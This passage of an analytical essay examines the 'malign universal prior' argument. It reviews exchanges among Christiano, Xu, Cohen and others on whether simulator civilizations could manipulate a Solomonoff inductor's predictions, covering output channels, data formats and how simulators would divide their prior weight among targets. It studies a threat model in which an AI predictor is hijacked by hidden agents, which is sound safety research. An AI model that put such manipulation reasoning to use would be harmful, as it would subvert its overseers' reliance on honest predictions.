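Christiano answered that the simulators need to do these computations only once and can then send the result over many channels. Xu similarly describes the search as a relatively fixed amount of work that is useful across many universes. This seems right for the theory, because a civilization that has learned how inductors arise can use that knowledge everywhere. It is less convincing for the exact historical records, because one simulated history covers every inductor in the same universe, but each further universe needs its own simulation. Xu acknowledges that if the way people use the prior depends on precise historical data, the simulators will need very precise simulations, which will require more computation.

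Christiano replied that the objection about the small return is self-defeating. If few civilizations are trying to influence the prior, that influence is available to any that try, and if so many are trying that it has become worthless, then simulators already control most of the prior. This reply works as long as the influence is worth much more than the resources needed to gain it. If simulating a single exact history takes more resources than any decision in Predictoria is worth to the simulators, they will stay away even with no competitors.

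Christiano said that it hardly matters if the job is too hard in 90 per cent of universes, and indeed this would reduce the simulators' combined weight by only 3.3 bits. The difficulty would have to deter all but one in a million simulators to eliminate a 20-bit lead. However, Christiano's estimate of the simulators' starting weight already excludes those who don't try, so the 20 bits probably include some of this loss.

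For the same reason, small universes don't matter much if there are enough big ones. Christiano expects the largest 1 per cent of universes to determine what counts as a lot of computation, and some of their inhabitants may be interested in small universes like ours. Restricting the simulators to that 1 per cent would carry a penalty of 6.6 bits. Whether these universes are large enough depends on how many histories the simulators have to run, which nobody has estimated.

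One commenter under Xu's essay argues that complicated worlds so outnumber simple ones that inhabitants of the simple worlds would "run out of room" if they tried to simulate everything they might want to influence. There are only about a million programs of 20 bits, but about 10^30 of 100 bits. If each short program contained one civilization and each civilization could simulate one universe, nearly all of the longer programs would never be simulated.

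But a universe with a short description can still be large. Twenty bits might specify laws under which space and time go on forever, with room for any number of simulations. And getting little attention doesn't make a complicated universe safe, because its intended model has to include the same complicated laws and so loses weight too. The commenter's argument is stronger if usable resources are finite. A civilization that can run only a thousand histories has to leave out almost every candidate universe, even if it understands them all. The commenter also says that anyone with so much computing power probably has better uses for it than a slight chance of influencing strangers.

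### Simulating an inductor that runs the simulators

All of this assumes that a computer can simulate the inductor. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, but a computer can approximate it, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes. One approximation is to run the first N programs for N steps each and count only what they have printed by then. As N grows, the result gets closer to the universal prior, though no computation can determine how close it is.

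Nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* that the simulators can't simulate the people they could influence. They live in a computable universe, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. They can simulate people who use a fast approximation, but an approximation that has to deliver answers on time will cut off slow programs, and the program that simulates their universe is extremely slow. It has to evolve life, wait for a civilization to work out its physics and then run other universes before it outputs anything useful. A commenter under Wyeth's post notes that a limit on running time would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis.

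Simulators who want an exact copy of Predictoria need more computing power than everything in Predictoria uses, including its inductor. But the inductor needs more computing power than the simulators do if it is to run their program until it prints their message, so the two requirements conflict. Xu expects simulators in rich universes to find it fairly easy to predict how people in simpler ones use the prior, but the inductors in those simpler universes would be too weak to run the simulators.

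Simulators may be able to get around this, because the camera's record comes before the big computation. Suppose people in Predictoria film for a year and then switch on a gigantic inductor. Simulators could reproduce the year of film without running the inductor, and the inductor could afterwards run the simulators. The simulators would need to understand the inductor well enough to know what to print next, but they wouldn't have to repeat its computation. This no longer helps once people have acted on earlier predictions and filmed the consequences, since the record then depends on what the inductor computed.

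In that case, the simulators have to simulate an inductor that is running them. Nostalgebraist points out that a universe can simulate itself only with a delay, because most of it is doing something other than running the simulation. By the time the simulated inductor reads a bit from the simulated simulators, the real simulators will have written that bit long ago and can't change it. They might try to reason ahead of the simulation, and Nostalgebraist grants that they could guess which channel the inductor will go on using. But he thinks they would find it much harder to guess what they will want to write there, since they would have to forecast the far future of another world.

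One reply in the thread is that a practical inductor wouldn't run the simulators. It would think about them for a while and draw conclusions, and the simulators could simulate that much thinking without simulating themselves. This avoids the delay, but both sides now rely on approximations of each other. An inductor with 10^30 operations available for a decision might use 10^20 of them to model the simulators. The simulators in that model might get 10^10 operations for their own model of the inductor, and the simulators within that second model would get one.

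Nostalgebraist doubts that we can ignore these errors just because the first one is small. In some physical problems, a tiny effect changes the whole outcome. For instance, air has very little viscosity, but if a theory leaves it out, the theory won't include the thin layer of slow air around a wing and will give the wrong forces on the wing. Nostalgebraist doesn't claim to know whether coarser and coarser models nested inside one another would settle on a stable answer.

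Another commenter thought it reasonable to assume that they settle down, and gave the example of a chess program, which has to consider what its opponent will think about its own replies, and so on without end. Programmers can stop this after a few levels by pretending that both sides then move at random, and the program still plays quite well. The example fits the simulators' choice of which inductors to influence, because a rough idea of what an inductor will do can be enough for that. Copying a record that the inductor has already helped to shape requires more accuracy, because a single wrong bit eliminates the simulators' program.

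## Guessing the output channel and data format in the Game of Life

Simulators who have an exact copy of a target's record still have to put it where a short program will read it. They live inside that program's computation and can't see which part of the computation ends up in the output. Conway's Game of Life is a convenient universe for studying this problem because its physics has only two rules. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbors are on.

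All cells update together at each tick. Three cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks. No influence travels faster than one cell per tick. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of such patterns, so the grid can support very complicated processes, but nobody has seen anything like natural evolution on it.

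*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life to estimate how short the simulators' program could be. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the laws, 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid (one bit per cell), and 2 bytes for an output channel of the form "read this cell every so many ticks". Rounded up, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu notes that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a variant of the game, but growth and copying are much simpler than intelligence. Xu's range for the whole program is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

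The allowance for the channel is small because Xu assumes that the cell takes almost no information to specify. The inhabitants have to work out which cells have such short descriptions. They also have to guess how often the programs read a cell, from what moment, and whether "on" counts as 1 or 0. Finally, they have to work out the format of the target's observations. If they guess the channel wrong, the programs that print their string have hardly any weight, and if they guess the format wrong, the string itself is wrong.

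### Focal points and short descriptions

Guessing a channel resembles a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which two people gain something if they make the same choice but can't communicate. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangement. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Asked to say "heads" or "tails" and match an unseen partner, 36 out of 42 said heads. Asked to tick the same square as a partner on a grid of sixteen, more than half ticked the top left corner. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*. It stands out, and each person expects the other to notice this too, even though it is no better in itself than the alternatives.

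Xu doesn't use Schelling's term, and neither do Cohen and Christiano in their 2021 exchange, but some comments under Xu's essay describe a similar idea. One reviewer suggests that the simulators would put their data at "high-symmetry locations", and Kosoy suggests that they would use the simplest microscopic parts of their universe that they can control. Xu similarly reasons that an inhabitant of the Game of Life should choose regions near the cells that were on at the start, since those cells are simpler to specify. The inhabitant should also expect a program to report a cell's state directly, because reporting the opposite state takes an extra instruction.

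An important difference from Schelling's game is that the stranger in New York is also trying to find you and has to think about what you will expect, while a program does neither. The universal prior already contains a program for every channel, and each program's weight depends only on its length. The simulators therefore have to estimate how much weight each channel gets.

A place can therefore stand out to the inhabitants and still be a bad channel. They might revere the cell where their first ancestor appeared, but a program would need a long description to find it. Another cell might have coordinates that the programming language happens to express in a few bits, even though no inhabitant had ever noticed it. The Moon in Xu's example is an obvious landmark to us, but a program would need a great many bits to describe it.

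The simulators also don't need a signal marking the output channel. Christiano argues in a 2016 essay that a person who set up the computation would gain little by marking the channel and would do better to let the inhabitants guess. Cohen thinks such a signal is barely possible anyway, since nothing the machine writes on its output tape affects the world inside. A program could at most make some location look special. The inhabitants would then have to develop a superstition about that location that matched the real output rule, and the instructions for all this would lengthen the program.

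### Channels that start too early or run too fast

The shortest rule for reading a cell probably starts at the first tick, but the output of a program with that rule will almost certainly differ from the target's data long before anyone evolves. Phil Goetz gave two more examples of rules with problems. A program might scan the whole grid row by row once the grid has stopped changing, but the inhabitants have little control over that final state, and nearly all the bits would be the same. Or it might print every successive state of the grid, but then, before intelligent life appeared, it would already have printed more bits than our universe could ever read. Xu replied that the prior includes every computable rule, not only these two, so the inhabitants can look for a better channel among the others.

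Distance can also make channels inaccessible. Xu points out that we can never affect most of our universe, because even light from here won't reach it, and many of the simplest places to read may lie there. This should be less of a problem in a Game of Life that starts from a single small square. Cells outside the square stay off until activity spreads to them, so everything on the grid originates in the square. The inhabitants could try to travel back to it, though they might have to clear away a lot of debris before using it.

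According to Xu, Christiano's general answer is that simple rules are just as useless to the intended model. A program that predicts a person's typing has to start reading at a particular time and place, and can't save bits by starting at the beginning of the universe. The simulators only need a channel that is simple compared with those of other programs that predict equally well.

Some fairly short rules also start late. Suppose life controls the grid after 10^40 ticks. A rule that starts at tick 10^100 takes only a few more bits than one that starts at tick 0. Few numbers have such short descriptions, so the inhabitants could list them and prepare for each one. They would have to keep control of the cell until the rule starts, which could be much harder than finding the number.

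Alternatively, a program could print nothing until a particular event occurs. Goetz couldn't imagine how a short program could wait for the inhabitants to choose to produce a bit. Christiano later described rules that print only under conditions that never occur naturally but that a civilization could bring about. In the Game of Life, a program might read a cell every thousand ticks and print nothing until the cell has been on for one reading, off for two, on for three, and so on up to a hundred. The sequence is easy to describe, but it covers 5,050 readings, so a cell that flickered at random would have a 1 in 2^5050 chance of producing it on any given attempt. Inhabitants could produce the sequence deliberately to make the program start printing, then display the target's record. The program needs extra instructions to recognize the sequence, and nobody has worked out how many bits they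 would take.

A rule that reads a cell at every tick is shorter than one that also states an interval, but the inhabitants couldn't simulate a camera on Earth fast enough to produce a new bit every tick. Xu replies that they could finish the whole computation first, store the record, and broadcast it later.

That still requires a machine that can set the cell freely at each tick, which may be physically impossible. Gliders in single file, for example, disturb one another unless they are at least 14 ticks apart, so one stream can deliver at most one bit every 14 ticks. Other machinery might be faster but might still not be able to control every tick. Xu answers that the simulators would then use the simplest channel they can control. An interval of 1,024 ticks, for example, takes few bits to specify because it is 2^10, and it gives the machinery more time to set the cell.

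The simulators would also have to guess how often the program reads the cell. If they hold each bit on the cell for 1,000 ticks and the program reads every 500, it will print every bit twice, and 0101 will come out as 00110011. They could cover several likely intervals by using a different cell for each.

### Cohen's objection from unknowable output rules

All of this assumes that the inhabitants can estimate which channels are simplest. Cohen argued in his critique of the 2016 essay that they can't, because the rule for writing output is independent of everything they can observe. He describes a machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and writes on a separate output tape that it never reads. Each step depends on the machine's internal state and the symbols it is reading.

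Suppose the machine has ten internal states and reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. In each of the 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations, it might write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38. All of them are compatible with the same visible physics. The inhabitants may discover that internal state 7 organizes most of what happens in their world, but they can't infer from this whether the machine writes anything in state 7. Cohen thinks that simulators who build a conspicuous beacon mistakenly assume that what matters inside their world also matters for its output.

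Cohen adds that for every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes 0 in the same situation. Inhabitants who want to produce a 1 therefore have no idea which action would do it.

He also thinks that a simple region would be a particularly bad guess for the output channel. A program that an inductor gives a lot of weight after seeing much data is probably one of the shortest that fit the data. But if its output came from a simple region, a shorter program could presumably produce that region's contents without computing the rest of the universe. The inhabitants should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world. Changing those features would take a lot of resources, and a few enthusiasts couldn't do it unnoticed in an unused part of the world, because they would need to reshape parts of society that everybody else cares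 about.

### What happens to the opposite bit

Christiano answered the argument about 0 and 1 by pointing out that the simulators output the target's whole record followed by the bit they want the target to predict, not just a single bit. In this example, the record is 0101 and the simulators want the target to predict 1, so they display 01011 on a cell by switching it on for 1 and off for 0. Two equally long programs read the cell.

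| How the program reads the cell | Output | Effect on a target that has seen 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| On means 1 | 01011 | The program still fits and predicts 1 |
| On means 0 | 10100 | The target's first bit rules the program out |

The program with the reversed reading has lost its weight before the decision, so it never predicts 0 there. Christiano gives the same argument for simulators who encode the bits as two frequencies of light. A channel that decodes the frequencies in reverse prints the whole string with its 0s and 1s swapped, so it is eliminated because its output doesn't match the target's data.

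Cohen's symmetry still limits what simulators can do before there are any data. Christiano agrees that they can't increase the share of strings in the prior that start with 1. Once the target has seen a record, that record rules out the programs that reverse it, which breaks the symmetry. The simulators lose only the weight of the reversed programs. If those made up half of the total, the loss is one bit, or less if Xu is right that a reversed reading takes extra instructions.

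Christiano says that none of the 3^80 rules would read a camera either. A record on a hard drive consists of magnetized patches on a disk that moves through space at high speed. A rule that only chooses what to write in each of the machine's 80 existing situations can't find those patches and turn them into a clean string. The intended model needs many extra instructions to do that, so the fair comparison is between all the ways of adding instructions to the same physics. Those instructions have to refer to something in the universe that the machine computes, and the inhabitants can study how long a description each thing needs.

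Cohen accepted that some output rules would add fewer instructions than others. He also withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are completely ignorant. They know that their world's output has a fairly short description in terms of the world itself, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes that string more likely to appear in the output. But he thought this gave them only slight and imprecise control.

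Cohen's argument against simple regions seems weaker once the inhabitants start writing there. A cell that physics alone controls may have a shorter explanation than one that describes a whole universe. But if the cell displays a billion bits copied from a camera in another universe, a shorter program can't reproduce them simply by leaving out the civilization, because the civilization put them there. Cohen's argument does give the inhabitants a reason to ignore regions whose contents they can't change.

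### A test with four channels

Cohen also offered a mathematical limit on how well the inhabitants can guess. It uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to state the answer. If the inhabitants can't learn the right channel and choose one at random, the average logarithm of their chance of choosing correctly can't exceed the negative of the entropy, however intelligent they are.

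We can test how much this matters with four channels. Suppose that they have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the combined weight of the programs that compute the simulators' universe. The entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The inhabitants might choose each channel with probability equal to its share of the weight, always choose the most likely channel, or write the same string on all four.

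| Policy | Average share of the weight reached | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares | 34 per cent | 1.54 bits |
| Always use the likeliest channel | 50 per cent | 1 bit |
| Use all four channels | 100 per cent | none |

The first figure comes from ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64. Matching the shares gives the highest possible average logarithm, −1.75, so Cohen's limit is correct. But simulators who always use the likeliest channel reach more weight, although their average logarithm is minus infinity because they never use the other three. The average logarithm is the wrong thing for them to maximize because the prior contains programs for all four channels, and the target adds up the weights of every program that prints the right string, so there is no single true channel to find or miss.

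Christiano suggested in his 2016 essay choosing between conflicting channels in proportion to their probabilities. In the 2021 exchange, he agreed that a civilization that understood the situation really well would do better to concentrate on the single best set of channels. In this example the difference is only about half a bit. Using several channels at once gains more, as long as the simulators can write on one without spoiling another.

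Whether they can do that matters much more with 3^80 possibilities. If every rule were equally likely and required a different action, even the best choice would reach only one part in 3^80 of the weight, a loss of about 127 bits. But the same record can appear on thousands of cells, so programs that read different cells don't conflict. Conflicts arise between programs that read the same cell at the same times but interpret it differently. For example, the simulators can't satisfy both a direct and a reversed reading of one cell. If they write the record on one cell and its reverse on another just like it, they reach half the weight of the pair, no more than if they had written the record on both.

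Xu expects a few channels to be enough, because each extra bit of description halves a program's weight. By controlling very small regions of space, the simulators might then get most of the influence they could have. That would hold with, say, one channel of each description length, since the ten shortest would have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. But the number of possible descriptions also doubles with each extra bit. If the number of usable channels grew nearly that fast, the weight would be spread over many more places, and the simulators would have to control a much larger region.

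Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would gamble on a channel at all. If one slot machine always pays 0.9 and another pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, nobody should toss a coin and then act as if the second were certain to pay 1. Christiano answered that the simulators have options other than random guessing. If they want influence and choose the plan they expect to give them the most, they should do at least as well as they would by guessing. Cohen replied that even the best plan might be nearly worthless. That could well deter them from any plan that takes a lot of resources, but it is a weaker objection to writing a stored record on a few cells that nobody else needs.

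### One camera against the channels simulators can control

A very small chance of controlling the output may still be enough, because the intended model's chance of reading the right camera is also very small. In Christiano's made-up example, given some physics, perhaps 2^(−1000) of all output rules read one particular camera on the old Earth, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The simulators' channel would then take 400 fewer bits to specify than the camera's. Cohen later tried to count the bits, first guessing that successful control would take about 40 and then lowering his guess to 25.

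A participant in the 2018 discussion agreed that awkward channels were a problem for both sides, but thought Christiano's argument needed the simulators' channel to be much less awkward than the camera. Christiano expects this because the simulators can choose the least awkward channel available, whereas the camera's builders knew nothing about the underlying program and weren't trying to make their data easy to find. He also counts cameras among the things an embedded civilization can control, so on his view the simulators' best channel is at least as good as the best camera they could build.

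To read a hard drive in the Game of Life, a program has to find a moving object made of an enormous number of cells, then recognize patterns that represent bits only because someone designed the drive that way. Inhabitants who understand the rules could instead write the record to one cell at regular intervals, and they could choose a cell in the small region where everything started. Christiano argues that more programs read from there than from distant regions. Something like this has to be true on an infinite grid, because the weights of all the places add up to a finite total, so most places must have almost no weight.

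Simulators could also make many copies of their record. Suppose some rules pick an interesting structure in the universe and read what is written on it. If 10^30 such structures exist at the same time as the camera, picking the one that holds the camera's record takes about 100 bits. If simulators put their record on one in every million structures, picking a copy takes only 20 bits, however many structures there are. Christiano's other suggestions include arranging star-sized clumps of matter, building a quadrillion cameras, and making the record the most common string that some recording procedure would find.

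Christiano admits that the camera has two advantages. It exists earlier in history, and the world around it contains fewer interesting things that a program might read instead. He considers both effects small but doesn't calculate them. The size of the first depends on how programs specify time, and a rule that selected the earliest structure of some kind would favor an old camera over anything built a billion years later. The second seems manageable if the simulators can fill a reasonable share of their universe with copies.

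Christiano challenged Cohen to find a plausible rule that outputs a camera's bits. Christiano would then try to describe a simpler rule that reads something the simulators control. He seems likely to succeed when Cohen's rule points to a place on the grid, since a single cell is much easier to describe than a hard drive. It is less clear whether he would succeed against programs that search the universe for data with some special property, because an important camera's record might have that property too.

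### Bit order and frame rate

The observation format raises a similar problem about the target's universe. A camera might record the brightness of its first pixel as 200, which is 11001000 in binary. Some devices transmit the lowest digit first and would send 00010011 instead, which differs in the first bit. A wrong frame rate may take longer to show up. Cameras running at 25 and 30 frames per second can record the same first frame, but if anything is moving, their second frames will differ because one camera takes it 40 milliseconds later and the other 33.

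Simulators who have computed the target's exact history can look at the bits that the simulated camera sends to the inductor. Those who know only how civilizations usually build such devices have to guess the format. Schelling's idea fits better here than it does for channels, because the people who design cameras and the people who design screens need to agree on a format. They often settle on a few standards for local reasons. For instance, television engineers in Europe and the United States chose different frame rates because their electricity supplies had different frequencies. Simulators might learn to predict some standards from such circumstances.

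Using every possibility at once works less well for formats than for channels. Simulators can write the same string on four channels without losing anything, but four formats require four different strings, and each channel can carry only one. Suppose that 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of otherwise similar targets use the four formats, and that the simulators divide the weight of their channels in the same proportions. They lose one bit with targets that use the most common format, two with the next, and three with each of the others. The average loss is 1.75 bits, the smallest possible for any division. If they instead put all the weight on the most common format, they lose nothing with the half of the targets that use it, but they have no weight with the rest.

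Cohen's entropy limit therefore applies to formats, because each target uses only one and strings in any other format fail. When the uncertainty is small, the loss is too, and simulators who start 20 bits ahead can lose three and still be 17 ahead. But the losses from separate conventions add up. Ten independent choices between two equally common options would reduce the lead on each target by another ten bits.

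Compression could make the loss much larger. The JPEG format, which many digital cameras use, rounds off the details of an image according to a table of 64 numbers, and manufacturers can choose their own tables. If the simulators could only narrow each number down to eight equally likely values, guessing the whole table would take 192 bits. The intended model doesn't need those bits, because it computes what the camera's chip does along with the rest of the universe and reads the data after the chip has compressed them. Simulators who rely on statistics would therefore do better to target cameras that store raw images, unless they can find out which table a camera uses.

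## One civilization imitating the data of many inductors

Because each channel carries only one string, a civilization that wants to influence a thousand inductors has to divide its channels among a thousand records. The civilization in Christiano's 2021 story faces this problem, though he warns that the story isn't particularly realistic. For example, he uses Turing machines to keep it vivid, but thinks real inductors would more likely use something else.

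The civilization's members care a lot about their own world. They have long wondered whether they exist mainly in the imagination of someone elsewhere who is thinking about the universal prior, and they take this possibility more seriously once they find that their physics fits in a 22-state Turing machine. They devote a tiny part of their resources to influencing such people. For a civilization that has spread through its universe, that can still mean "a billion billion years of effort".

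### How one civilization can print many strings

In his critique, Cohen imagined people who live inside a single machine and believe that someone is running it to make predictions. They would expect that their world's output had matched that person's data so far and that the run would end at the first mismatch. Most of them would want life to continue as before. Cohen thought that copying another universe's data would make no sense to them, and that deliberately printing a wrong bit would be suicide.

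Christiano answered that the same civilization, with the same physics, appears in infinitely many programs that differ in how they read out bits, so it has no single machine to protect. The simulators use only the programs that haven't started producing output. Nobody has to run these programs, because Christiano has in mind inductors that reason about the universal prior without computing it. When an inductor's data rule out one of the programs, the civilization loses only some influence over that inductor.

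The simulators can put each target's record on a different channel. They can also reuse a cell after target A's record is finished, writing target B's record there for programs that start reading later. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that they can avoid channels whose use would damage things they value.

The simulators can also write different strings in different branches of their history. In Cohen's version of the universal prior, each machine reads a tape of random bits as it runs, so the same laws can lead to many histories. If the simulators toss a coin to choose between A and B, they write A's record in half of those histories and B's in the other half. An inductor adds up the weight of every history that prints its data, so the simulators have half of their weight in A's sum and half in B's. Splitting the channels evenly between A and B would have the same result.

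### The cost of spreading evenly

Neither Christiano nor Cohen calculated how much total influence a civilization gains by spreading its effort, but a simple model can illustrate it. Suppose that there are N equally valuable targets with different data. For each of them, let R be the *weight ratio*, which is the simulators' total prior weight divided by that of the intended model. The model makes these assumptions:

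- The intended model is the simulators' only rival.
- Each unit of the simulators' weight carries one string.
- The simulators copy every record perfectly, although *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* gives reasons to doubt that they could.
- Their influence on a target equals their share of the remaining weight when the decision comes, so full control of one decision counts as 1.

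If the simulators divide their weight evenly, each target gets 1/N of it, which is a loss of log₂ N bits. The ratio at each target falls from R to R/N, so their share there is (R/N)/(1 + R/N), or R/(N + R). Adding up N such shares gives the total influence:

NR/(N + R)

For simulators with R = 1,024, a head start of ten bits, the results are as follows.

| Targets | Loss at each target | Share at each target | Total influence |
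|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 99.9 per cent | 0.999 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 97 per cent | 31 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 50 per cent | 512 |
| 32,768 | 15 bits | 3 per cent | 993 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 0.1 per cent | 1,023 |

Simulators who put all their weight on one target waste nearly all of it, since 1/32 of that weight would still give them 97 per cent of the influence there. Adding targets increases their total influence, but the total can never reach R. Going from 1,024 targets to a million only doubles their influence and requires about a thousand times as many records. If many of those records come from different universes, each of which needs its own simulation, the extra influence may not be worth the computation.

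Weak simulators gain almost no influence by targeting more inductors. If R is 1/1,024, targeting one inductor gives them an influence of 1/1,025, and targeting more can't raise their total influence above 1/1,024.

R measures the head start before the simulators divide their weight among targets. In the earlier example of a universe with 2^100 places, simulators who aimed only at the camera would save all 100 bits that the intended model needs to find it. Spreading over 2^30 suitable targets reduces that saving by 30 bits, leaving the anthropic update of 70. The lead of up to 20 bits implied by Xu's and Christiano's guesses already accounts for this spreading, so we shouldn't subtract for it again.

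Cohen had calculated the penalty for spreading by subtracting the bits saved by the anthropic update from the bits needed to specify the camera. Christiano thought it simpler to take the logarithm of the number of predictions the simulators want to influence. Both methods give 30 bits in this example, but in a realistic case Cohen's method would require subtracting one giant number from another to get a fairly small one.

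The best number of targets also depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose that the owners of each inductor act on whichever outcome it assigns a higher probability. The simulators then control a decision completely if their share is over 50 per cent, and otherwise have no control over it. With R = 1,024, they could control 1,023 decisions, but they would control none if they targeted a million inductors. If people instead cancel any project with at least a 1 per cent predicted risk of disaster, simulators who want to stop projects need only a 1 per cent share, and they could stop about 101,000.

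### Dividing the weight among unequal targets

Real targets would differ in value, and the simulators would have a bigger head start with some than with others. Let v be the value of controlling a target's decision, and let a be the share of the simulators' weight that they point at it. With the same assumptions as before, they should choose shares that add up to 1 and maximize

Σ vᵢRᵢaᵢ/(1 + Rᵢaᵢ)

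A small increase in target i's share raises this total at the rate vᵢRᵢ/(1 + Rᵢaᵢ)². The rate is vᵢRᵢ when the target has no share, and it falls as the share grows. If two targets with shares had different rates, the simulators could do better by moving some weight from the lower to the higher. At the best division, all targets with a share therefore have the same rate, λ. A target gets a share only if its vᵢRᵢ exceeds this common threshold, and the share is then

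aᵢ = (√(vᵢRᵢ/λ) − 1)/Rᵢ

In the following example, the threshold is 4.

| Target | Value v | Weight ratio R | v × R | Best share of the weight | Simulators' influence there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 per cent | 80 per cent |
| B | 4 | 25 | 100 | 16 per cent | 80 per cent |
| C | 20 | 5 | 100 | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | none | none |

This division is worth 20 to the simulators, because they have 80 per cent of the influence over decisions worth 25 in total. If they devoted everything to C, they would get only 16.7.

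Christiano's rule weights each target by its value and by the prior weight that its inductor gives to the simulators' universe. If the intended models all have the same weight, the simulators would divide their weight in proportion to v × R, which would be worth about 17. The rule gives A, B and C equal shares even though they need very different amounts. A third of the weight would raise the simulators' influence on A from 80 to 97 per cent, but most of it would be more useful at C, where their head start is small and the decision is worth 20 times as much. Christiano offered the rule only as an intuitive description, and in this example it still achieves 85 per cent of the best possible result.

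The simulators give D no weight, even though it is worth three times as much as A, because the first bit of weight there would bring in value at a rate of 3, compared with 4 at any of the others. The owners of D are safe only while the simulators are short of weight. If every weight ratio doubled, D would get a share too.

### Attempting it with a small probability

The simulators can also try to influence inductors with some probability and otherwise do nothing. Christiano's narrator calls this the most important way to reduce the resources they expect to use. Acting with a probability of 1 per cent loses about seven bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). Christiano doubts that a civilization would actually give up those bits, but he wants to show how few resources they could expect to use.

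A civilization can reduce the average resources it spends on simulating another universe, and still produce a complete record, by running the whole simulation in one history out of a hundred. It could also spend 1 per cent of the full resources in every history, but some tasks can't usefully be divided this way. A simulation that stops after 1 per cent of the other universe's history may not have reached the target, so it would be useless.

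Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the cost and the benefit together. If a pair of shoes costs $100 and you aren't willing to pay that much, you could buy them with a probability of 1 per cent. Your expected cost would be only $1, but so would your chance of getting the shoes be only 1 per cent. He didn't see how a coin toss between two policies could be worth more than either one. This is the usual view in decision theory, where a random choice between two actions is worth the average of the two.

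Christiano agreed that randomizing reduces the simulators' weight, but pointed out that their influence isn't proportional to their weight. If they outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9 per cent of the *posterior*, the weight that remains after the data have ruled out other programs. If they act with a probability of one half, the ratio falls to 500 to 1, but they still have 99.8 per cent.

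| Probability of acting | Average cost | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 1/2 | 50 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| 1/100 | 1 per cent | 90.9 per cent |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

With a lead of 1,000 to 1, deciding at random whether to act can be better than always acting or never acting. Suppose the simulators value control of the decision at 1 and the resources for a full attempt at 5. Always acting would leave them about 4 worse off, and never acting would gain them nothing. Acting with a probability of 1 per cent would use resources worth 0.05 on average and bring in 0.91, a net gain of 0.86.

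A tax office that audits returns at random benefits in a similar way. Auditing one return in twenty takes a twentieth of the work but may produce most of the honesty that auditing everyone would, because taxpayers respond to the chance of an audit before they know whether they will have one. The shoe shop, by contrast, responds only to an actual purchase.

Cohen's objection is right for simulators with far less weight than the intended model. If the intended model outweighs them by 1,000 to 1, they have about 0.1 per cent of the posterior when they are certain to act and about 0.001 per cent when they act with a probability of 1 per cent. Acting with the lower probability saves them 99 per cent of the resources but loses them 99 per cent of their influence, as in the shoe example. Christiano also allows that his argument could fail if other civilizations compete for the same prediction, or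 if some third hypothesis has much more weight than the intended model.

Christiano says that if the simulators' programs are X bits simpler than the intended model, anyone who expects the intended model to win has to argue that the simulators wouldn't act even in 2^(−X) of worlds. If the programs are 20 bits simpler, that is about one world in a million.

Cohen had another objection, which seems right to me only in part because it concerns motives rather than weights.

 

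Cohen rejected the idea that a civilization with a 1 per cent interest in influencing inductors would act, 1 per cent of the time, as if it cared about nothing else. He is right that mixed motives don't make people behave like this. A person who cares a little about stamps doesn't sell the house to buy stamps on one day in a hundred. But a large lead gives simulators a different reason to randomize, since a small chance of acting gets them most of the influence.

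That reason holds only if the inductor responds to the probability of an attempt and not just to the result of one toss. An inductor that used the exact universal prior would do so automatically, because the prior includes the histories for every result. One that only reasons about the prior has to work out what the simulators would do. Christiano says that the simulators could commit to a policy early enough for the inductor to take it into account, or simply be predictable. If they can't affect the inductor's beliefs about them, they can't manipulate it at all.

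He is uncertain how many civilizations would think their choices are connected to an inductor's beliefs in this way. If only a small fraction do, the simulators lose weight accordingly, and if none do, the argument fails. But he suggests that someone studying the universal prior might simulate the early stages of civilizations to see whether they make such commitments. Those civilizations would then have an ordinary causal reason to make them, since the commitment would change what the observer believes.

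The simulators also have to keep the commitment. In the example with a cost of 5, they spend the full 5 in the histories where they act, for a prize worth only 1. A civilization that considered only its own history after the toss would give up. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* proposes a similar 1 per cent policy for rival civilizations, which also depends on them keeping to it.

### Specializing in a few targets

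Simulators with little weight might prefer to concentrate on a few inductors. Cohen pointed out that any particular inductor would then probably not be among them. If there are 100 equally attractive targets, a civilization that spreads over all of them loses 6.6 bits at each. If it picks one at random, it loses no bits at that one, but any given inductor has a 99 per cent chance of not being targeted.

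Cohen added that this luck disappears if many civilizations choose independently. About 1 per cent of them will pick any given inductor, and together they have 6.6 bits less weight than the whole group, so the inductor faces the same total weight as if every civilization had spread its effort evenly.

If simulators pick k targets out of N at random, a given inductor has a k/N chance of being a target and faces a weight ratio of R/k if it is. The average ratio is R/N whatever k is, because picking fewer targets raises the weight on each one proportionally. But the average influence does depend on k, for example when R = 1,024 and N is about a million.

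| Targets picked | Chance that a given inductor is one | Simulators' share if it is | Average influence on a given inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9 per cent | about 1 in a million |
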